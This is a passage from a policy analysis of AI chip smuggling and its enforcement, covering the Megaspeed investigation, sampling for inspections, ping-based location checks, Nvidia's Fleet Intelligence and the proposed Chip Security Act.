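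GAO found that BIS's funding roughly doubled between fiscal 2013 and 2024, while its funded positions rose from 403 to 585. But BIS had no long-term plan for how many people it needed. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS FY2026 Congressional Budget Submission* (2025) put defence-related spending, which includes end-use checks, at $239 million for fiscal 2026, about twice the 2024 level. According to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Needs Better Communication About Export Licenses With Other Agencies, GAO Says* (2025), BIS asked for almost 200 agents and 18 export control officers. That would be a very large increase on the 247 enforcement positions it had in 2024, if BIS could fill the jobs. A July 2026 letter to BIS, published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), raised concerns about its staffing and a slowdown in enforcement.

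### What a sample can show

An inspector does not have to look at every server. Suppose a company has received 1,000 servers, and the inspector picks some serial numbers at random from the seller's delivery list and asks to see those machines. The chance of finding at least one missing is roughly:

chance of finding a gap = 1 − (1 − share missing)<sup>number checked</sup>

If 100 of 1,000 servers are missing, an inspector who checks 30 at random has about a 96% chance (1 − 0.9<sup>30</sup>) of finding at least one missing. If only 20 are missing, the chance falls to about 45% (1 − 0.98<sup>30</sup>). The exact chances are slightly higher because the inspector wouldn't pick the same server twice.

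| Servers missing out of 1,000 | 10 checked | 30 checked | 100 checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 65% | 96% | Nearly 100% |
| 20 | 18% | 45% | 87% |
| 5 | 5% | 14% | 39% |

A small sample is good at catching large-scale diversion but not the loss of a few machines. That is acceptable for AI chips, since a handful of servers makes little difference to China's total.

Inspectors have to draw their sample from the delivery list. If they pick 30 machines from the data centre's racks instead, they can't detect missing machines, because every machine in the sample is one that is still there.

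Even with the right list, the formula assumes that the owner can't prepare for the visit, but the owner and the host government usually know about it in advance. Suppose a company claims to have 500 servers at each of two sites but has only 600 in total. It can show 500 at one site on Monday and drive 400 of them to the other by Thursday. Checking serial numbers should reveal this, unless someone has moved the labels too, as Sun allegedly did in the Supermicro case. Inspectors could visit both sites on the same day, but that takes more staff.

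A perfect count also shows only what was on site that day. A company that moved servers as fast as Company-1 allegedly did in the Supermicro case could pass an inspection and empty the building within a month.

Inspections by the seller have the same weakness. According to a news report quoted by Epoch AI, the $120 million order of smuggled servers for a Chinese appliance company was large enough to trigger a mandatory on-site inspection by Nvidia. Epoch AI still counts all 2,400 chips as diverted. Tom's Hardware also mentions an accusation that the Chinese AI company DeepSeek set up "ghost" data centres in Southeast Asia to pass audits and then shipped the chips onward.

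C4ADS calls for "meaningful post-sale end-user verification". To be meaningful, it would have to include repeat visits at short notice.

### The Megaspeed case

Megaspeed, the Singaporean cloud company that accounts for much of Epoch AI's list of missing chips, has been inspected several times, but nobody has publicly accounted for all the processors it imported.

Megaspeed took its present form in 2023, when the Chinese gaming and cloud company 7Road split off its Singaporean business, according to The New York Times' *A Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales* (2025). 7Road's owners include the Chinese central government. A Chinese subsidiary would have needed a licence to buy advanced AI chips, but a Singaporean company did not. Nvidia concluded that Megaspeed's owner was based outside China and had no Chinese shareholders. That owner is a shell company. A reporter who went to its address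 found an accounting firm whose employees did not know how to reach the director. C4ADS writes that Megaspeed's ultimate owners may have ties to China.

Bloomberg reported that by November 2025 Megaspeed had imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware containing at least 136,000 processors. Thairath Online attributes these figures to Malaysian and Indonesian customs data. Nvidia's staff visited Megaspeed's sites and catalogued equipment equivalent to about 86,000 processors. The difference is about 50,000 processors, or 37% of the imports.

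If that many were really missing, checking only ten processors chosen at random from the import records would have found at least one missing about 99% of the time. The inspectors' difficulty was getting a complete list of deliveries and access to every place where the hardware might be, not the size of the sample.

| Date | Who checked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | BIS, at a data centre in Malaysia | Nvidia hardware still in boxes, according to people familiar with the visit |
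| June 2025 | BIS and Singaporean law enforcement | Not published |
| October 2025 | Nvidia | No evidence of diversion, according to Nvidia |
| November 2025 | Nvidia | Everything where it should be, according to Nvidia |
| December 2025 | Nvidia | Missing hardware found in other warehouses, according to Nvidia, which gave no number |
| Promised in November 2026 | A US law firm hired by Megaspeed | None yet |

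The boxed servers worried American officials because some companies show new hardware to inspectors and later ship it elsewhere. These servers may only have been waiting for power. The Times reported that officials suspected some chips had gone to China but had no conclusive evidence.

The Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) confirmed much of the official timeline on 16 November. Commerce opened its investigation in 2024, asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025 and carried out the Singapore check in June. Its agents interviewed Alice Huang, whom the departments describe as Megaspeed's chief executive. The Justice Department now leads a criminal investigation, but the departments announced no charges.

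Alice Huang's job at Megaspeed is disputed. The company's corporate filings list her as managing director only until November 2023, but the company says she left in August 2025. Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026) reports that Singaporean police found insufficient evidence that she had committed an offence, but concluded that she had knowingly given inaccurate information to downplay her role. An inspector who relied on the filings would have missed one of the people running the company.

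*Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarises further Bloomberg reporting that also casts doubt on Nvidia's account. Two of the eight data-centre operators that Nvidia told Washington it had visited said they had no Megaspeed hardware. Malaysian records show that Megaspeed imported at least 17,544 of Nvidia's GB300 chips in November 2025, five months after Nvidia says it stopped all sales and shipments to the company. Nvidia says Commerce later allowed it to send parts and replacements, but $787 million of chips is a large amount for that purpose. Another company may have sold Megaspeed the chips from stock.

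Nvidia also gave US officials a count of the chips that its hardware partners had sold to Megaspeed, and Bloomberg found that the count was 50,000 too low. This may be connected to the gap between the 136,000 imported processors and the 86,000 that Nvidia catalogued. If Nvidia checked the racks against that count, no chips would have seemed to be missing. Nobody has confirmed this explanation. The customs figures could also be too high if the same servers went from Malaysia to Indonesia and both countries counted them as imports.

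Power contracts might help settle the question. Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary Speedmatrix leased 18 megawatts from the data-centre company DayOne, according to Malaysiakini's *Data centre giant cuts ties with Megaspeed's M'sian unit amid Nvidia controversy* (2026). At 10 kilowatts for a server with eight H100s, that would power about 14,400 chips. At that rate, all 136,000 would need about 170 megawatts, and newer chips would need more. Megaspeed used other sites too, so an investigator would need all its leases.

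On 23 November BIS put Megaspeed and six related companies on the Entity List, citing a "significant risk" that they were or would become involved in diversion. The six include Megaspeed's parent company, Speedmatrix, and a Singaporean subsidiary of the Chinese technology company Alibaba that had a financial arrangement with Speedmatrix (Liang, *Megaspeed on US blacklist*, 2026). BIS did not say any diversion had occurred (Bot Mutiny, *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce*, 2026).

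The listing came more than two years after the BIS visit to Malaysia. According to the Times, Megaspeed bought about $1 billion of Nvidia technology in the three months from late June 2024 and roughly another $1 billion in the nine months after that. The inspection made officials suspicious but did not stop the purchases. The listing had a faster effect. DayOne began contacting its lenders the next day and is moving to end Speedmatrix's contract.

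Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and told the Times in 2025 that it complied fully with American export rules. On 12 November 2026 it said it had cooperated with US inspections and hired an American law firm to lead a "comprehensive census" of its processors, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026). The census will be much more convincing if the lawyers start with customs and sales records, not Megaspeed's own inventory, and give BIS the serial numbers.

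Congress has learned little about Nvidia's checks. In an interview with two House committees on 1 December, Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, could not say how many chips the company had sold to Megaspeed or what due diligence it had done, according to the Republican majority's summary. *‘Troubling and potentially telling’* (Gioino, 2026) also quotes the senior Democrat Gregory Meeks as saying that Huang now accepted that some Nvidia chips had been diverted to China, though this is not an admission about Megaspeed.

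Two days later Huang told the Senate Banking Committee in writing, "I did not believe Megaspeed was diverting chips to China." He adds in *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026) that Nvidia is still investigating, has created the post of chief compliance officer and has developed software called Fleet Intelligence to help detect smuggling. The committee's chairman, Tim Scott, said he would demand that Nvidia preserve its records, according to *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026).

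Like any seller, Nvidia has a financial interest in finding that a large buyer has done nothing wrong. This is a good reason not to rely on its own inspections of such customers.

### Import certificates and delivery verification

During the Cold War, the United States and its allies had a similar problem with computers and machine tools that might end up in the Soviet bloc, so they involved the buyer's government in documenting exports. The buyer obtained an import certificate from its own government, promising to bring the goods into the country and not to send them on without permission. The exporter needed this certificate to get a licence. When the goods arrived, local customs could issue a delivery verification, which went back to the exporter's government. BIS later dropped the general requirement.

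An import certificate might have stopped the alleged orders through Thailand earlier, because the Thai companies would have had to explain the orders to Thai officials. A certificate would also give Malaysia the importers' names, which its trade minister says he doesn't have.

Delivery verification would probably not have caught the servers that Greg Lui allegedly sent to Kuala Lumpur, because they did arrive and customs could truthfully have confirmed it. But the buyer would have broken a promise to the Malaysian government by sending them on, so the Malaysian official who allegedly heard about the onward shipment two months later would have had a local rule to enforce. Neither the delivery record nor the promise would help against someone who ships chips straight to Hong Kong as "adapters", because that person never applies for a licence.

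The extra work looks manageable. Speedmatrix received more than 200 shipments of restricted Nvidia technology in a year, so Malaysian customs would have had to certify about four a week for one of the region's largest buyers. Honest importers would object to waiting for another document, and transit countries might not want to vouch for private companies. Governments would also have to send the certificates to each other directly, because smugglers able to forge contracts could forge these too.

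A certificate that expires would deal better with servers that are removed later. If the owner had to show the servers again every year, selling them to China would at least make the next renewal difficult.

### A register of chips and owners

In November 2026 Bloomberg traced a restricted Nvidia rack in Shanghai to its manufacturer, as *Nvidia Blackwell chips pledged for $14M loan at Huang-linked site* (Stan, 2026) describes. The company Shanghai Shuoyao had pledged the GB300 NVL72 rack as security for a loan, and the loan documents included its serial number. Reporters entered the number in a public warranty database and found that the Taiwanese company Gigabyte had built the rack.

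They could get no further because Gigabyte declined to name the first buyer. The data centre has links to Alice Huang, but there is no public evidence that the rack passed through Megaspeed. Shuoyao describes its ties with Megaspeed as "limited to ordinary commercial cooperation".

A government register of chips could extend the search. Manufacturers would enter each chip's serial number and first buyer, and every later owner would have to report a sale or a move to another site. If a chip turned up in Shanghai, BIS could look up its last registered owner and ask what had happened. In the Megaspeed case, the company could be asked to show particular processors listed in the register, instead of arguing about totals. The register would also give inspectors the complete delivery list they need to draw a sample.

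A smuggler would not update the register, so it would still list the chip in Johor after the chip had left for China. The register is therefore most useful alongside inspections. It would have been less useful against the alleged Supermicro scheme if inspectors had trusted the stickers on the dummy servers.

The database would not be especially large. Epoch AI's middle estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents is about 3% of the world total, which implies roughly 22 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. The number of physical chips is smaller, because newer ones count as more than one H100, and many countries register more cars than that. Keeping it accurate would be harder. If owners replaced 5% of 20 million chips each year, they would have to report a million changes for repairs alone.

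Cloud companies would probably object that a register reveals how much computing power they have and where it is. That information would be valuable to competitors and foreign intelligence services. Companies outside the United States may also dislike giving the US government an inventory of their equipment. BIS could reduce these concerns by letting manufacturers hold the records and requesting them only for an investigation, but then it would depend on manufacturers to keep complete records.

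### Reports from sellers

Sellers could also be required to tell BIS about their customers without being asked. The November 2026 rule already requires reports on sales to American companies in the five high-risk countries. BIS could require every server maker to report the buyer, the address of the data centre and the serial numbers, as well as any order the maker refuses because the buyer seems suspicious.

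In the Thai case, a report of the first failed order would have let BIS alert other companies that English might have approached.

In the alleged Supermicro scheme, insiders gave the company's compliance team false information, so the company's reports to BIS would have been false too. But BIS would still have seen one Southeast Asian company buying $2.5 billion of servers in two years, and it could have asked whether the buyer had enough electricity to run them.

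The duty would have to cover server makers as well as Nvidia. Bloomberg found that Nvidia had undercounted its partners' sales by 50,000, which suggests that Nvidia may not know how many of its processors a large customer has.

Large sellers already keep most of this information, so most of the added work may be reading it. Banks must report suspicious payments and send the US government millions of reports a year, partly because they fear punishment for not reporting. BIS has far fewer staff to go through such reports. Sellers may also complain that reporting a customer drives it to a competitor, though this matters less if the rule covers every company that handles chips under US export controls.

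Nvidia reasonably complains that Commerce never sent it an "is informed" letter, a formal notice that sales to a particular customer need a licence. According to the Times, US officials did tell Nvidia about their concerns after the September 2024 inspection. Both accounts can be true, but a formal letter would have made it much harder to dispute what Nvidia knew.

### Matching customs data

Customs services could compare their records of individual shipments. Malaysia seized 30 servers in October. If the exporter had described them accurately to customs in its own country, an automated comparison could have found the mismatch with the Malaysian papers before anyone opened a crate.

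Delivery records can be detailed enough to trace a single shipment. The Times published one for a June 2024 shipment from Los Angeles to Speedmatrix in Kuala Lumpur. It lists $25.4 million of servers, the Nvidia H800 and the shipment's bill number. The HS code is 8471.80, although servers usually fall under 8471.50. Two customs services comparing totals by product code might therefore miss the shipment, but they could find it by its bill number.

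Matching export and import declarations works less well when both are true. The records for Lui's alleged shipment to Malaysia might have agreed. To catch the alleged onward shipment, Malaysian customs would have to link the servers leaving the country to the ones that had arrived earlier, perhaps under another description and another company's name. Serial numbers on both the import and re-export declarations would make that much easier, provided the smuggler had to present the machines for inspection.

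Governments would need legal agreements, compatible software and staff to follow up the mismatches, many of which would be innocent mistakes. Traders would object to foreign officials seeing their prices and customers. Governments can be reluctant too, as Singapore says it found when it asked the United States for help with its Megaspeed investigation. Garekar (2026) reports in *Singapore, US commit to continue discussions on Megaspeed case* that the two governments have since agreed to continue their discussions. Wong reports that Singapore is meanwhile checking end users and documents itself.

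China is unlikely to help the United States enforce controls against Chinese companies, and Hong Kong follows Beijing on foreign policy. The other governments could therefore trace a server only as far as the last country that agreed to share its records.

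## Checking a chip's location remotely

A chip can provide evidence of its location even in a country that won't share customs records, as long as its owner keeps it online. The usual method is ping-based verification, in which a computer at a known location sends the chip a short message (a "ping") and times the reply.

### How a timed reply limits distance

The check relies on the fact that no signal travels faster than light. It has four steps:

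1. A trusted server at a known place, called a landmark server, sends the chip a random number as a challenge and starts a timer.
2. The chip signs the number, using a secret key stored inside it to calculate a code that nobody without the key can produce.
3. The server stops the timer when the code arrives and checks it against the manufacturer's record for that chip.
4. The server converts the elapsed time into a limit on how far away the chip can be.

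The challenge is random so that the owner can't prepare an answer in advance. The signature shows which chip replied, so an ordinary computer in Singapore can't reply in place of a chip in Shenzhen.

The signal has to travel both ways, so:

maximum distance = signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 km per millisecond. If a server in Singapore receives a chip's reply 10 milliseconds after sending a request, the chip is at most 200 × 10 ÷ 2 = 1,000 km away. It could be in Johor or on Sumatra, but not in Shenzhen, which is about 2,600 km from Singapore, because a reply from there would take at least 26 milliseconds.

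Radio signals are faster, at about 300 km per millisecond. A cautious checker would use that speed, because it can't be sure that the whole route is fibre. The choice sometimes matters:

| Round-trip time to Singapore | Limit at fibre speed | Limit at radio speed | Does it exclude Shenzhen? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 ms | 200 km | 300 km | Yes |
| 10 ms | 1,000 km | 1,500 km | Yes |
| 20 ms | 2,000 km | 3,000 km | Only if the signal went by fibre |
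| 40 ms | 4,000 km | 6,000 km | No |

The method is much better at confirming that a chip is where it should be than at showing that it isn't. Busy networks, indirect cable routes and the time the chip takes to sign all delay the reply, and each extra millisecond adds 100 km to the chip's maximum possible distance from the server at fibre speed. A chip in Johor with a poor connection and a chip in Shenzhen might both take 40 milliseconds to answer. But a fast reply is strong evidence that the chip is nearby, as long as the key is safe, because the owner can't make a reply arrive sooner than physics allows. The server can reduce the effect of temporary congestion by sending many challenges and using the fastest reply.

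The method suits Malaysia and Singapore well because they are far from China. It is harder to use in Vietnam, where C4ADS found shipments of restricted chips, because Hanoi is only about 140 km from the Chinese border. A server in Hanoi would have to receive a reply within 1.4 milliseconds to rule out, at fibre speed, that the chip is in China, and signing the reply might alone take longer than that.

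### What the method needs

The secret key needs the most protection, because anyone who copied it could use another machine to answer location checks from a permitted country. The chip's firmware, the built-in software that controls its basic functions, must also be secure. A common safeguard is attestation, in which the hardware signs a report about its identity and the software it is running.

According to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026), Nvidia supports attestation only on Blackwell and its successor, Vera Rubin. That leaves out the H100 and H200. On Epoch AI's assumptions, about half the chips smuggled into China in 2025 were from these older generations. New checks would also do little about chips already in China, because their owners have no reason to connect them to a landmark server.

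The landmark servers have to be close enough to the data centres to give useful limits on where a chip could be, and someone other than the chip's owner has to run them. The computing load would be small. If 20 million chips each answered one challenge a week, the servers would handle about 33 replies a second in total.

Following up on chips that don't respond would take much more work. A smuggler is unlikely to let a chip send a signed reply from Shenzhen, so the usual sign of diversion would be a missing reply. But chips also fail to respond when they break, lose their connection or are stored in a warehouse until electricity is available. If 1% of 100,000 chips didn't respond in a given week for such reasons, someone would have to find out why for each of those 1,000 chips.

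The checks need a rule for chips that don't respond, because otherwise a smuggler could defeat the system by unplugging the network cable. For example, the owner might have 30 days to reconnect a chip or explain its absence, after which BIS could send an inspector or hold up further sales. Checks with such a rule would have made the alleged scheme involving Supermicro servers harder to hide, because the dummy machines could not have signed a challenge, whatever labels they carried.

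Some legitimate data centres keep their machines off the internet for security, so outside servers can't reach them. These sites would need a trusted device inside the building, an exception, or physical inspections.

### How accurate the checks are

Most published tests of this kind of measurement involve ordinary computers. *Constraint-Based Geolocation of Internet Hosts* (Gueye, Ziviani and colleagues, 2006) estimated the positions of computers from their reply times to several servers, with a median error below 25 km in Western Europe and below 100 km in the United States. *Octant* (Wong, Stoyanov and Sirer, 2007) had a median error of 22 miles (about 35 km).

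Those results are encouraging, but nobody in the tests was trying to hide a computer. The researchers also estimated a position from typical delays, which is less secure than setting an upper limit on distance. A computer that deliberately delays its replies can make the estimated position wrong, but it can only raise the upper limit.

Voltgrid News reports that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) puts the accuracy of ping-based checks on chips at about 20 miles at best. That is enough to distinguish Malaysia from China, but not two neighbouring data centres. It might not even distinguish Johor from Singapore, across a narrow strait. Since November, an in-country transfer in Malaysia can need its own licence, but a location check would miss a server that moved to another company nearby.

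It also can't show who is using the chip, so it doesn't address rented computing. Voltgrid News also warns that an opponent with enough resources might fake a chip's location. This is a good reason to combine the checks with occasional inspections, though defeating the protection on thousands of chips would cost a smuggler much more than forging an end-user statement.

A timed reply could also settle some questions about a chip's location that other evidence can't. Unemployment Labs found traces of Blackwell chips in Chinese AI models but could not tell which country the chips were in. FDD Action's *Support H.R. 3447, the Chip Security Act, and Other Measures* (2026), an advocacy group's campaign document, cites a Reuters report that DeepSeek trained its latest model on Blackwells smuggled into China. If those chips had been replying to a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds, DeepSeek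 could have disproved the report.

### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence, a free service introduced in 2025, can already provide some of this evidence. It helps customers monitor the condition of their chips and verify each chip's identity and location. According to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026), it assesses location from server data and communication delays. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that the tool is open source, so outsiders can examine the published code.

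On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" outside the United States to use the tool. Neoclouds, such as Megaspeed, are companies that mainly rent out AI chips. Stanciuc (2026) writes in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to 'protect American technology'* that the records feed BIS audits. She also cites Bloomberg's view that the wider compliance plan is a shift from Nvidia's earlier opposition to tighter controls.

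Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 data-centre chips. Even if all of them were Blackwell chips, each worth 2.5 H100s, they would amount to 250,000 H100-equivalents, or about 1% of the world total at the end of 2025. The new requirement should raise that share, but Nvidia has not said when it starts, which models it covers or what happens to a company that refuses.

Customers install the software themselves, so they can presumably remove it. Nvidia's main leverage is withholding future sales or other benefits. *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* (Tom's Hardware) cites a report that cloud providers in the region must join the monitoring programme to qualify as official partners. That would matter to a company that plans to stay in business, but not to a shell company that has already received its servers.

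The requirement also covers only one kind of buyer. A smuggler could avoid it by claiming to want the servers for its own use, as the buyers in the Supermicro and Zheng cases allegedly did. It also does not apply to American neoclouds.

Megaspeed would have been a better test because its GB300 chips support attestation. Fleet Intelligence could have given investigators a list of the chips that were online and their approximate locations, to compare with the import records.

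Honest sellers may welcome the tool if it gets them licences sooner. Richard Rudometkin of International Computer Concepts, an American server company with a regional base in Malaysia, told Martin that the company would adopt it if that helped customers get approval. But he worried about "vilifying an entire region" and called the new rules another hurdle for customers who had already passed background checks.

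In his Senate statement, Huang conceded that "no company alone can stop smuggling". Nvidia's software can't help much if BIS lacks the staff to investigate missing chips.

### Trackers and satellite positioning

In August 2025 Reuters reported that US authorities had also secretly put location trackers in some shipments of AI servers that they considered at high risk of diversion, hiding some in the packaging and others inside the servers. Such trackers could have been useful in the Lui case, in which the first delivery to Malaysia was allegedly genuine and the servers left for China later.

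A tracker can give investigators evidence without the buyer's cooperation, but it only shows the location of the box or server case it is attached to. If someone removes the processors and leaves the case in Malaysia, the tracker stays there too. Its battery also runs down, and smugglers can search for it, as Reuters reported resellers in China were already doing. Trackers are therefore better for gathering evidence against a suspected smuggler than for monitoring millions of chips over several years.

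Satellite positioning is an apparently simpler alternative to timing replies. A cheap receiver can calculate its location to within a few metres outdoors, but the signals are weak and often don't reach machines inside a data centre. An antenna on the roof could pick them up, but the receiver would then report the antenna's position, which may not be the chip's. The owner could also block the signal or feed the receiver a false one. If the chip signed its coordinates, the signature would prove that the chip sent them, but not that they were true.

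| Method | What it can show | Who gets the evidence | Can the owner stop it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timed, signed reply | How far a particular chip can be from a server | Whoever runs the server | Yes, by disconnecting the chip, but the checker notices the silence |
| Fleet Intelligence | Identity and approximate location of monitored chips | The customer, and BIS through audits | Probably, by removing the software, at some risk to future sales |
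| Hidden tracker | Where a box or server case has gone | The investigators who placed it | Yes, if the owner finds it |
| Satellite positioning | The antenna's coordinates, if the signal is genuine | Whoever receives the reports | Yes, by blocking the signal or disconnecting the receiver |

### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, a bill before the US Congress, would require some form of checking for exported AI chips. Representatives Bill Huizenga, a Republican, and Bill Foster, a Democrat, lead it in the House, and Senator Tom Cotton leads it in the Senate. FDD Action argues that BIS can't keep up with the current scale of smuggling without technical help, which is persuasive given how few officers BIS has abroad.

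The Chip Security Act, as introduced in May 2025, would have required location verification on chips within 180 days. A marked-up draft from July 2025, the House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), extends the deadline to a year and lists alternatives to ping-based checks. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a later version by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026.

A version from June 2026, which Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, proposed adding to the House defence bill, names four kinds of "chip security mechanism":

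- periodic audits or inventories at the approved site
- periodic statements that all the chips are accounted for, from a US-headquartered company, its subsidiary or another organisation that the Commerce Secretary considers reliable
- ping-based verification through a trusted landmark server
- any other method, or combination of methods, that the Secretary thinks can show with significant confidence that nobody has illegally diverted the chip to a country of concern

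The Secretary could require different methods by region and company. An American cloud company might only have to account for its chips in writing, while a new Malaysian company would have to let a landmark server time its chips' replies.

The requirement would apply when someone exports, reexports or transfers a data-centre chip abroad, so chips already installed abroad appear to be exempt while they stay with their owners. It would not apply to chips inside the United States. A smuggler who relabelled chips in an American warehouse and sent them to Hong Kong as "adapters" would break the new rule as well as the old ones, but nobody would know to check those chips unless the manufacturer had already built in the mechanism.

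If the president signed the June version into law on 20 December 2026, for example, its timetable would be:

| Time limit | Commerce Department's task | Date |
|---|---|---|
| 210 days | Report to Congress on the methods it plans to propose | July 2027 |
| 270 days | Publish proposed rules | September 2027 |
| One year | Issue final rules and require the mechanisms | December 2027 |
| Two years | Report on possible improvements, then again each year for three years | December 2028 |
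| Two years after that assessment | Require the improvements, if it chooses | December 2030 |

Commerce could act before these deadlines. It could also waive the requirements if they unduly burdened American competitiveness, they conflicted with national security, and its other export control powers had not dealt with competition from foreign chips outside the rules. To issue a waiver, it would have to give Congress 30 days' notice and a detailed quantitative analysis.

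Supporters have tried to pass the bill as part of the National Defense Authorization Act, a defence bill that Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. The House approved its fiscal 2027 version by 216 votes to 212 in July 2026, according to *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill* (Williams, 2026). The same month, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (Office of Sen. Jim Banks, 2026), a news article on the senator's website, reported that a package of changes to the Senate version would include the Chip Security Act, the MATCH Act on chipmaking tools and the AI Overwatch Act, which would temporarily ban sales of the most powerful chips to China.

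On 3 December Senator Tim Scott agreed to add all three bills to the defence package. Faisal (2026) reported the next day in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that Scott's approval was the last the leaders needed and that they could release the text within days. Passage therefore looks likely, but the Chip Security Act was not yet law on 4 December, and its final wording could differ from the June version.

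### Is it feasible?

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents American chip companies, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Foster says that Nvidia, a member of the association, told him tracking was feasible. He recalled the company's representatives reacting with "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review interview. Nvidia never put this in writing and did not respond to the magazine's request to confirm his account.

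Foster is promoting the bill, so his account of a private conversation is imperfect evidence. Nvidia's decision to require Fleet Intelligence two and a half weeks later makes his account more believable. Still, the association and Nvidia may have been answering different questions. Measuring the delay to one chip is easy, but doing it reliably for millions of chips whose owners may be trying to cheat is much harder. Smaller chip designers may also lack Nvidia's software and hardware protections.

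The June version addresses part of this objection by requiring only techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" when the law takes effect. If ping-based checks proved unreliable, Commerce could require audits. Commerce also could not use the Act to mandate a location mechanism that needs physical changes to the hardware. This makes the bill easier to carry out, but it might also rule out stronger protection for the keys in future chips.

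### Could it create a back door?

In August 2025, Nvidia objected to proposals for kill switches, which would let someone disable a chip remotely. It argued that chips "should not have kill switches and backdoors" (hidden ways into a system) because hackers could exploit them, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia opposes potential kill switch feature in exported chips* (2025).

China has raised similar concerns. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged back-door risks in the H20. A year later, Beijing also objected to the plan to put the three bills in the defence package (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). Other foreign buyers may dislike the checks for the same reasons they might dislike a register.

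Supporters can argue that a timed reply doesn't give the landmark server access to the customer's data or the power to stop the chip. But any new networked software can contain mistakes, so outside security researchers should be able to test it. Open-source code makes that easier, though customers would still have to trust the closed firmware underneath.

The June version states that nothing in the Act "may be construed to direct the Secretary" to require features that hinder a chip's functions, such as a kill switch or geofencing, which stops a chip from working outside a permitted area. The Act therefore does not order Commerce to require these features, but it does not clearly forbid Commerce from requiring them under some other power.

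Foster's next proposal also makes Nvidia's concern more reasonable. He plans to introduce a stricter bill in 2027 that would require a licence to operate an advanced chip and check that licence before the chip could connect. This would reduce the problem of silence, because a diverted chip might be unable to join the others in a data centre. It would also give whoever controlled the licences some power to stop chips from working, which is close to what Nvidia objected to.

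American companies could lose foreign customers who decided that monitoring made the chips untrustworthy. For now, those customers have few equally good alternatives. FDD Action quotes an estimate by Chris McGuire, a former US official, that the best American AI chips are about five times as powerful as Huawei's best. The waiver lets Commerce respond if that advantage disappears.

### Is it too weak?

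Other critics think the bill would do too little. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) objects that the bill calls for "periodic" rather than random inspections, allows too much time and makes a government register of chips optional. Rehman claims no legal experience, but the point about inspections is strong because owners can prepare for visits they expect.

Supporters can answer that "periodic" allows surprise visits, that the deadlines are only upper limits, and that Commerce can create the register if it chooses. They can also argue that a year is a reasonable time to write rules for technology that companies and customers have to trust. That argument is stronger for ping-based checks than for audits, which BIS and Nvidia already carry out.

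The June version is also weaker in places than the March one that Rehman criticises. The March version required the final rules to include a duty to tell BIS when a mechanism could not rule out that a chip had been diverted, but under the June version they only "may include" one. This change could matter more than the deadlines, because without such reports BIS might never find out that a chip had stopped responding.

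Commerce could correct most of these weaknesses when it writes the rules. It could require frequent timed replies from companies with no track record, demand reports of chips that don't reply, and send inspectors at short notice. But the same law would also let it accept written assurances from a wide range of companies it considered reliable, and many chips would then never have to reply to a ping.
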